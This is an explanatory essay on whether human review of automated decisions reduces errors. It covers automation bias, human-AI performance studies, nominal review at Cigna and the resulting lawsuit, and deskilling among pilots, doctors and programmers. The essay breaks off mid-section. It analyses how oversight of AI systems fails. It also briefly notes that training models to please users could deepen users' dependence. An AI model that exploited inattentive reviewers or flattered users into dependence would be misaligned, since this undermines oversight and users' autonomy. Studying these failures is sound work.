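The effect of review depends on three numbers. A share *e* of the system's outputs is wrong. The reviewer reverses a share *h* of the wrong outputs and, by mistake, a share *f* of the right ones. If a decision has only two possible results, such as granting or refusing a claim, each reversal either removes an error or adds one. Review therefore reduces errors only when:

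*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose a system decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer checks the decisions and reverses 40% of the wrong ones, which removes 20 errors. If she also reverses 3% of the 950 right decisions, she adds 28.5 errors on average, and the total number of errors rises from 50 to 58.5. If she reverses only 1% of them, she adds 9.5, and the total falls to 39.5. The total stays at 50 if she reverses about 2.1% of them.

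Mistakenly reversing even 3% of the right decisions matters because they outnumber the wrong ones by 19 to one. For review to reduce errors, *h* has to be more than 19 times *f*. The requirement gets stricter as the system improves. If only ten of the 1,000 decisions were wrong, the reviewer who mistakenly reverses 1% of the right ones would remove four errors and add 9.9. The same reviewing that reduced errors with the old system would increase them with the better one.

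An office that doesn't know these numbers can check whether more than half of her reversals are correct, which is an equivalent test. In the example, 41% are correct when *f* is 3%, and 68% when it is 1%. To find out, the office could give a sample of the reversed cases to a second person, who decides them without seeing either earlier answer.

The formula gives every error equal weight, but some errors do more harm than others, as with the appeals in Huq's argument. Even when *f* is 3%, review does more good than harm if each error the reviewer removes is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as each one she adds.

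### Why reviewers accept wrong outputs

Automation bias lowers *h*, because reviewers miss wrong outputs that they don't check properly. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that this bias leads to, in a summary of earlier research. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem the system didn't flag. A disability examiner makes an error of commission if she accepts a mistaken "deny". She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a scan on page 840 because the software didn't highlight it. Omissions are probably harder to prevent, since she has no output to question.

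Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts their explanation of automation bias, which is based on how people divide their attention. People have limited attention, so if a system is usually right, they can save attention for other work by checking it less. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, mainly when other tasks competed for their attention, as they would for an examiner with forty files to clear.

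The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A more accurate system can therefore lower *h* as well as *e*. The same effect may help explain why Anthropic's testers were less likely to refuse a dangerous command after a long run of harmless requests.

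Fear of blame can push a reviewer towards whichever mistake is easier to defend. If she follows the system and it is wrong, she can point out that everyone uses it, but if she wrongly overrides it, the mistake is hers alone. In other jobs, blame may make people override too often. A judge who releases a defendant against a tool's advice may end up in the news if the defendant commits a crime, but nobody will find out that a jailed defendant would have caused no trouble.

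Time pressure is another plausible cause, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested its effect. Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, the expert's revised estimate crossed a threshold of 25% to agree with the AI. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. Time pressure didn't make experts abandon correct answers more often, but when they did so under pressure, their estimates were further from the truth.

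The researchers put the rate of automation bias at about 7%, or 38 out of 560. This probably understates how easily the AI misled the experts, because the 560 include assessments in which it was right or already agreed with them. But the difference between 29 and 38 is small enough to be due to chance, and after filtering, the researchers had too little data to do more than describe it.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. These workers had a reason to finish quickly and no stake in the tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent.

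That is a good reason not to assume that a doctor will behave like an online volunteer. But these experts also had a reason to get the answer right, whereas some employers reward speed.

### Whether people improve on the AI

Most experiments on people working with AI test whether the AI helps the person. To assess whether human review improves the outcome, researchers also need to know how the AI would have done alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, and only 171 of those results came with a test of the AI alone.

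People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people without it. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 70% of people working alone. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. An organisation that wanted only the best average score would have done better to use just the stronger of the two.

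The same researchers had found a similar result for older systems. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The findings apply directly to human review because in over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output.

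The most important factor was who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. One set of experiments shows the difference clearly, because the AI was equally accurate in both tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with the AI |
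|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

Giving people the final say over an AI's answers would raise the number of errors from 270 to 310 when checking 1,000 hotel reviews for fakes, but cut it from 270 to 100 when identifying 1,000 birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer over the AI's. People who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones have little basis for overruling software that is better at it.

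As AI systems improve, human review becomes less likely to make decisions more accurate. In the 2026 analysis, AI alone outperformed people at choosing between set options, which describes most of the decisions covered by laws on human review. A reviewer may still have information the system lacks, such as what a claimant said on the telephone. But if she has only the same information as the system and is worse at judging it, the evidence suggests that giving her the final say will usually make decisions less accurate.

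The two analyses differ on whether explanations help. In the 2024 analysis, showing people the AI's reasons made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, AI assistance improved people's performance more when the AI explained itself. That result doesn't prove that explanations help people catch the AI's mistakes. If the AI is more accurate than the person using it, that person can improve by following it more often, and a persuasive explanation may lead them to follow it even when it is wrong.

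The 2026 figures should be read with some caution. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. They also accepted only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so the analysis is likely to lag behind the newest models. The results vary so much between experiments that the averages can't predict how a particular office would do. Still, two analyses that shared almost no studies reached the same conclusion.

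### Oversight of government algorithms

Governments have adopted human review widely without much evidence that it works. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restricted decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasised that staff could use their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He concluded that people can't reliably do what any of these policies expect of them.

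His examples include both kinds of mistake in the formula. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were, so they accepted many wrong ones. Judges in several parts of the United States made the opposite mistake with risk scores. They often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased the number of people in jail. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

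One exception is Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate with the help of a tool that predicts whether a child is likely to be removed from home. An evaluation found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Human review can evidently work in some places, which is a reason to test each arrangement instead of assuming that it will work or fail.

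Green wants governments to test human review before they adopt an algorithm. An agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed form of human review works, and could not start using it until the public had reviewed and approved the plan. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, which can run a trial much more easily than a benefit claimant can. But a trial before adoption could make reviewers seem more effective than they will be, because their attention may fade after a year of mostly correct outputs. The agency would therefore need to repeat the trial after adoption.

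### A second per denial

The best-known example of human review that was reportedly almost entirely nominal is at the health insurer Cigna. Its PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") checks each claim against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts each test or treatment, and marks the claim for denial if its diagnosis isn't listed. Former employees told ProPublica that Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

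At the reported average of 1.2 seconds each, denying 300,000 claims would have taken doctors a total of 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for the same two months. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had cleared. One doctor had denied 121,000 claims in two months.

Proper review would have removed much of the reason for the system. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected this to add over 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Former executives said the usual process, in which a nurse and a doctor handle a denial, could cost a few hundred dollars. If those figures are right, denying these claims would have saved money only if reviewers spent little time on them.

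Cigna refused to cover a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although a patient can hardly document one without a test. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. Few patients go that far, and Cigna estimated that only 5% would appeal a PxDx denial.

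Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said that nobody goes without care because its reviews take place after treatment. That point has some merit, but a patient who has to pay $350 may well skip the next test.

### What happened in court

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and the patients alleged that Cigna's PxDx system had decided instead. Cigna argued that it had kept the promise because its doctors used the system.

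The judge rejected this argument in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that Cigna couldn't read the plans as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The patients also relied on a California law that lets only qualified clinicians make such denials. The judge wrote that, on the facts the patients alleged, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

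The ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. At that stage, the judge had to assume that the patients' factual allegations were true and decide whether the alleged conduct would break the law. He also held that three of the six plaintiffs couldn't sue over PxDx, because Cigna had produced evidence that it hadn't used the system on their claims and they had produced none that it had. In its later answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims violated federal employee-benefits law and that PxDx is an "algorithm".

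The case is moving slowly. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, two named plaintiffs remained, and a similar lawsuit was under way in Connecticut, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). On 30 October, the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million people, as Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. An earlier order had set the trial for November 2027, more than four years after the lawsuit began.

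### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer with too little time or information to control a decision may still be held responsible for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame even if she had little control over what happened, which protects the system's reputation and the organisation behind it.

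In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. US accident investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for poor oversight of its drivers and for doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention to a car that usually drove well. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

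The operator was clearly at fault, since watching the road was her job. But Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, and it could foresee the result much better than she could. Blaming only the operator lets the organisation keep the arrangement and hire another operator. Green similarly argues that government oversight policies can shift responsibility for an algorithm's harm from its suppliers and the agency's leaders to junior staff.

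Cigna's doctors fit the description only in part. Their signatures were on the denial letters, so patients blamed them and could not see who had designed the list. But doctors who approve denials without opening a file know they aren't reviewing anything, so they share the responsibility. And the patients sued the company rather than its doctors, so the legal blame is not falling on the person nearest to the decision.

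An organisation can avoid creating a moral crumple zone by matching responsibility to control. If a reviewer has three minutes for each file, she can reasonably answer for what a competent person would notice in that time, and the manager who set the limit should answer for the rest.

### What makes review more effective

Reviewers rely less on a system if they record their own judgement before seeing its answer. Researchers call this a form of cognitive forcing because it makes people think about the case first, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that it reduces over-reliance. But the experts who assessed tumour cells also made an estimate first, and they still abandoned 38 correct answers. Recording a judgement first also takes about as long as deciding the case without software. An office could save time by asking for an independent judgement in one in ten cases, chosen at random,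 which would also show how often the reviewer and the system disagree.

Planting errors gives a direct measure of *h*. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into luggage scans. If a claims office plants 100 wrong recommendations over several months and the reviewer catches 40, then *h* is about 40%, give or take ten percentage points. Planting errors also makes them more common, which may keep her more alert. The office has to remove any planted errors she misses before they affect a claimant. They also need to resemble the system's real mistakes, because a reviewer who notices an absurd recommendation may still miss a plausible one.

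She also needs enough time to check the evidence, and designers can reduce that time by making the evidence easier to check. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when verifying an answer is easy compared with working it out alone. A link to the page of the medical record that supports each statement makes verification much easier than a paragraph of confident reasoning does, because the examiner can open the page and see whether the statement is true.

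Human review doesn't help if reviewers get into trouble for disagreeing with the program. UnitedHealth, a large American insurer, faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, a program that estimates how many days of care a patient will need. In 2023, the company's subsidiary set a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the program's estimate, and staff who missed it risked discipline, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. The newsletter is a critic of the insurance industry, and the case is undecided. But under such a target, an employee who thought a patient needed 25 days when the program estimated 20 would have had a strong reason to keep quiet.

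Finally, an organisation should measure how often people reverse the system's decisions and how often those reversals are right. Counting successful appeals can be very misleading. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The company could accurately report that 99.8% of its denials stood, while its critics could accurately report that 90% of appeals succeeded. Neither figure gives the share of all denials that were wrong, because patients who appeal are likely to have stronger cases than those who don't. To find that share, an independent reviewer would have to decide a random sample of the cases.

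Reviewing only some cases can also work better than reviewing all of them. Suppose the 100 decisions with the lowest confidence scores in the claims system from the first example contain 30 of its 50 errors. The reviewer with an *h* of 40% and an *f* of 3% checks only those. She removes 12 errors and adds 2.1, so the total falls from 50 to 40.1, whereas it rose to 58.5 when she reviewed all 1,000. Checking only 100 would also give her ten times as long for each case.

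This approach depends on the system reporting low confidence in the cases it is likely to get wrong, and 20 errors would still go unreviewed. The 2026 analysis gives it some support, since combinations did better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that this is only a correlation, and in 2024 they had found just three experiments that assigned the parts in advance.

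### Review for reasons other than accuracy

Defenders of human review can accept this evidence and still argue that people affected by a decision should have someone to appeal to and someone who answers for the result, even if the error rate stays the same. Most experiments on human-AI decisions measure only performance, so they can't refute this argument.

An appeal is also likely to be more accurate than routine review. The reviewer hears from the person affected, who may have facts the system never received. And if people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, a larger share of the decisions she sees are wrong, which makes the condition in the formula easier to meet. If half the appealed decisions are wrong, she reduces errors as long as *h* is larger than *f*. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that in the private plans of Medicare, the US health programme for older people, patients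 appealed about 12% of refusals of advance approval in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals. Insurers may give in to some appeals because fighting them costs more, so not every reversal proves a mistake. But with so many reversals, it seems unlikely that most of the appealed refusals were correct.

Appeals can correct only the decisions that people contest. If only 5% of patients contest a denial, even perfect appeal reviewers will leave most wrongful denials in place. An organisation can correct more of them by making appeals easy, or by checking a random sample of denials and reopening similar cases when it finds a fault.

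Accountability is a weaker reason for routine review than it may seem. A signature on a decision is useful if the person who signed can explain it. If she never opened the file, her signature misleads the claimant into thinking someone considered his case, and may stop him from asking how the software works. An agency that can't properly review every decision would do better to admit that the software decides, name the official responsible for it, and have the reviewers work on appeals.

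## How people lose the ability to work without the system

A reviewer can catch a system's mistakes only if she knows the work well enough to recognise them, and she may lose that knowledge because the system now does the work. Researchers use the term "deskilling" for this loss of ability through lack of practice. It can weaken her control over the system even if she keeps all her authority and has plenty of time to check its work.

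### The operator who only watches

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how people who oversee automated industrial plants lose the ability to run them by hand. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators. On ordinary days, the system keeps the plant steady while the operators watch. Their skills fade because they no longer practise, but they still have to take over when the system can't cope. By then something unusual has probably gone wrong, so they need more skill than they did when they ran the plant by hand.

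Suppose a plant operator has to raise the flow of a liquid to a new level. An experienced operator makes a few adjustments and the flow rises smoothly, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects too far and makes the flow swing above and below the target. After years of watching an automated system do the work, a formerly experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. He may also struggle to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy correction.

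Operators who rarely run a process by hand forget how it works, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice, since people learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the effect. She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

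Watching the system doesn't solve the problem, because even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Some employers make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training should teach general strategies for solving problems. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they rarely have to step in.

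How an office divides the work affects how much practice its staff get. If a system decides the simple disability claims and sends the difficult ones to an examiner, she gets plenty of practice at difficult claims. If it decides nearly all claims and she steps in only twice a year, she gets almost none. But a new examiner in the first office would never see the simple claims on which her colleagues learned the job. Bainbridge argues from earlier research on control rooms and cockpits, so her paper can't show how quickly office workers lose their skills.

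### Reliance, over-trust and inability

People often use "dependence" for three different things, which need different tests.

| What is true of the person | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| She relies on the system: she uses it or follows its output | Count how often she uses it and how often she adopts its answer |
| She trusts it too much: she follows it when she shouldn't | Plant wrong outputs and count how many she accepts |
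| She can't do without it: her work is inadequate when it is gone | Take it away and test her |

A pharmacist who runs every prescription through a program that checks for dangerous drug combinations relies on it heavily. But if she catches its mistakes and can do the checks from reference books, she doesn't trust it too much and could work without it.

The pharmacist's rate of agreement with the program can't show whether she trusts it too much, and the same is true of the disability examiner who accepts every recommendation. Testing for too much trust requires planting errors in the program's output to see whether she catches them.

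The direct way to test whether someone can work without a system is to take it away and measure their performance, but what the result shows depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a caseworker decides 25 claims a day by hand and 60 with a new system. Two years later, her office switches the system off for a week. If she decides 25 a day again, just as accurately as before, she has lost no skill, although the office decides 35 fewer claims a day. If she decides only 18, she has lost some of her own ability. The office can distinguish between these cases only if it recorded her speed and accuracy before the system arrived.

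Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that researchers should measure unassisted ability before and after a period of use, with a delay and unfamiliar problems. Companies that run AI assistants can see millions of tasks and conversations, but they generally can't see what users could do alone. Fan also tried to use existing data on 181 university students, who scored much higher on assignments with AI available than in supervised exams without it. The assignments and exams differed in format, timing and stakes, so the gap didn't show how AI had affected the students' ability.

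### Airline pilots without their computers

Pilots are a good group to study because aircraft have had advanced automation for decades. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, flew with different combinations of automatic systems switched on.

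The pilots' ability to read the instruments and steer by hand was mostly intact, although only two of them ever practised with all the main aids off. During the arrival phase, they missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds without the autopilot or steering guidance, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with flying. The researchers had them navigate with older radio equipment instead of the flight computer. All 16 had learned to do this, but none had practised it recently. They could still operate the equipment, but often lost track of where they were and what came next. Three descended below the minimum permitted altitude, and only one completed the exercise without a significant error.

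The researchers also made instruments fail and switched off the warnings that would normally identify the fault. Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong. But when a single altimeter failed, five pilots didn't check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, all but one pilot slowed until the stall warning went off, and half set it off at least four times.

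Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their skills if they actively follow what the computer is doing. That is plausible, but the pilots whose thoughts wandered may have been weaker already.

The study used a small sample and had no earlier test of the same pilots, so it can't prove that automation caused the weaknesses. The copilot also withheld help that a real one would give. But the pattern matches a 1971 study that Casner and colleagues describe, in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of their memory for procedures. A pilot who can still steer an aircraft may therefore overestimate how well she could fly it alone.

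### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor looks. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) sets out their results.

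Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterward. The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the study did not assign patients or periods at random, so the patients could have differed, or detection could have fallen for a reason unrelated to AI, such as the season.

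A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. The researchers followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
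|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences such as patients' ages, the researchers found no significant difference in either group's performance before and after they had AI. The inexperienced doctors did better while they had AI, but there was no clear evidence that they had learned from it.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when researchers measured their unassisted work. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If doctors search less carefully while they are used to having help, the effect may wear off once the help is gone. The loss would then be temporary, but it could still affect a patient examined on the first day the system is down.

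Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors didn't rely on AI enough to lose any skill, since it didn't improve their detection even while they used it. The trial also can't rule out a moderate loss, because its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Some inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and the fixed order of the phases makes it hard to separate the effect of AI from ordinary changes over time.

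AI might also help doctors who are still learning to perform colonoscopies. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small retrospective study of six doctors, concluded that including AI in early training improved trainees' later colonoscopies. Together, the colonoscopy studies justify testing doctors regularly without AI, but they don't show that using AI usually makes doctors worse.

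### Programmers who never learn the skill

AI may stop people from acquiring a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with programmers learning Trio, a set of tools for writing programs that handle several tasks at once. According to Anthropic, which ran the study, the 52 participants were mostly junior software engineers who used the Python programming language every week but didn't know Trio.

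In one study, researchers randomly gave some participants an AI assistant for a 35-minute coding task, then gave everyone a quiz without AI. The AI users averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who worked alone. The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding out why code fails). The AI users finished the task about two minutes faster, but that difference could be due to chance.

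The group without AI made more errors during the task, including some about the ideas the quiz covered. Anthropic suggests this group learned by fixing those errors. An assistant that prevents every error may therefore remove some of the practice a beginner needs to recognise errors later.

Participants took the quiz right after the task, so it doesn't show what they would have known a month later. They had also never used Trio before, and a programmer who already knows it might lose nothing by having AI write routine code. But the result is a concern for companies that expect junior staff to check AI-written code, because participants did worst at the skill needed to check it.

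### What workers and conversations reveal

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of its use. Workers who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking on a task, while those who had more confidence in themselves reported more. Many also said their thinking had shifted from gathering information to checking it, and from solving problems to fitting the AI's answers into their work.

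The survey provides evidence about effort, but it can't show that anyone lost an ability. Someone may reasonably put little thought into a routine email and still be able to write a difficult one. The answers also depend on people noticing and remembering how hard they thought. Public fear of becoming dependent is also poor evidence of how many people are dependent.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They wanted to find out how often a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. They call these outcomes disempowerment.

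The researchers also used a four-level scale to rate the user's reliance and dependency on AI in each conversation. At the lowest level, AI is one tool among many. At the mild level, the user checks it habitually or feels uncomfortable without it. At the moderate level, she has difficulty functioning without it, and at the severe level she can't get through the day without it. Some users in the severe group asked for guidance before almost every action, with questions such as "should I shower or eat first".

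Severe cases were rare. The most common form of severe disempowerment, in which a conversation could seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Severe dependency appeared in more than one in 10,000. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have more than 10,000 involving severe dependency, though one person could account for several.

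Moderate or severe risk was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). In some cases, users asked the AI what to say to a partner, sent its words unchanged and came back for the next message. A few later regretted it and said the messages hadn't sounded like them. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risk more often than average, so a company that trains its models to please users could make the problem worse.

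These figures describe conversations, and the researchers couldn't follow people over time or test what they could do without AI. Someone in a crisis may say she can't cope without Claude and be wrong, or she may have needed as much support from friends before. Over 95% of the classifications were within one level of human ratings, but the scale has only four levels, so many mild cases could have been classified as moderate.

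Moderate or severe risk appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations on which users submitted feedback. The researchers don't know why, and the kinds of people who send feedback may have changed.

### Asking for explanations or for answers

How people use AI seems to matter at least as much as whether they use it. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers' screens and found six patterns:

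| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a few questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
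| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People who used the assistant to understand the work did better than those who used it to finish the work. The last group asked the assistant many questions but still learned little. They asked it to solve each problem rather than explain it. However, the groups were very small and participants chose their own approach, so the high scorers may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

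Trials that randomly assign the type of help give stronger evidence. In one that Fan describes, Bastani and colleagues had about 1,000 high-school students practise mathematics with or without AI. Students with an ordinary version of GPT-4 did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam where no one had AI. Students whose version gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice and not detectably worse in the exam. Both versions used the same model, so a company could reduce the harm by changing how its assistant responds.

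Using AI can improve people's ability to work without it. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes, reported by Fan, 211 students took supervised tests. When working without AI, students who had previously used an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among students who had asked for explanations. Students who had used the assistant to write text lost their gain once they no longer had the assistant.

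*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) found the opposite overall effect in randomised trials with 1,222 people. AI helped them at first, but they then did worse without it and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that people get used to immediate answers and lose the experience of working through a difficulty. According to Fan, the harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. The overall results may therefore differ partly because the trials differed in how many people used AI to avoid the work.

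Withholding answers isn't always better. In another trial in Fan's review, students who were only prompted to reflect on their work were much less likely to revise it than those given direct suggestions. A beginner may not know enough to benefit from "What do you think is missing?", and an expert may already know the answer and only want the assistant to type it. Fan's review isn't systematic. Most of these trials also lasted weeks at most, so nobody yet knows what several years of either kind of use would do.

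For people who already have a skill, the safest approach is probably to keep using it. If the caseworker who decides 60 claims a day with her system worked by hand one day in ten, at 25 claims a day, she would decide 565 claims every ten days instead of 600, a loss of about 6%. Her office could also use those days to check whether her unassisted work was getting slower or less accurate.

### Skills that people can afford to lose

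Many people can no longer do long division or find their way with a paper map, and most of them have suffered little from it. Calculators are cheap and reliable, and if one breaks there is usually another nearby. Practising an old skill takes time that someone could spend learning a more useful one. A rule that people must always stay able to work without their tools would have required a lot of pointless effort.

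Sharma and colleagues don't consider someone disempowered if they lose the ability to navigate by the stars but gain GPS. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to perceive the world accurately, judge what matters to them, or act on their values. People can also be disempowered without losing any skill, for example by sending an AI-written comment that doesn't express what they think.

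Losing a skill is riskier when people rely on an AI system than when they rely on a calculator, because an AI system can give a fluent wrong answer to a clear question. A calculator gives the right answer to whatever sum someone enters, but even its users need part of the old skill. A shopkeeper who types 4,500 instead of 450 needs a rough sense of the total to notice her mistake, though she doesn't need to know long division.

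People have less control over a system if they lose the skills to notice its mistakes or to take over from it. Someone may have the first skill without the second. For example, a driver may notice that her satellite navigation is taking her to the wrong town but be unable to plan the route herself.

Noticing that something is wrong may not be enough. The pilots saw a strange reading but followed the faulty instrument anyway. They also needed to work out which instrument to believe. Programmers need to be able to debug and read code for a similar reason. Anthropic expects remembering the exact wording of commands to matter less as AI writes more code. That seems right, because a programmer can look up a command much more easily than she can notice a flaw she doesn't understand.

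How much skill people need to take over depends on whether the system can safely stop. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, but an aircraft can't shut down in flight. If a payroll program fails two weeks before payday, staff who notice the failure have time to find an expert, whereas a pilot whose computer fails has to fly with the skills she has at that moment.

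A disability examiner may use an AI system that recommends whether to approve or deny each claim. She loses little if she can no longer add up a claimant's monthly earnings without software, because anyone can check the sum. But if she can no longer tell whether a scan supports the claimed injury, she has no independent basis for questioning a recommendation to deny the claim. Her agency could test whether she still has this skill by giving her some old claims each year without the recommendation and comparing her answers with the ones she gave before she had the system.

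## How organisations come to depend on a system, and how they can withdraw from it

An agency can lose the ability to decide claims without its software even if its examiners keep their skills, because it may not replace those who leave. Its work also depends on things that no single employee controls, such as file formats, deadlines and contracts. These usually change one at a time, and each change can look sensible to whoever approves it.

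### From a trial to a system nobody can remove

Suppose a city's permit office has 12 checkers who each review ten building applications a day. The office tries a system that reads the drawings and recommends a decision. During the trial the checkers still review everything themselves, so the city could cancel the subscription and lose only what it had paid.

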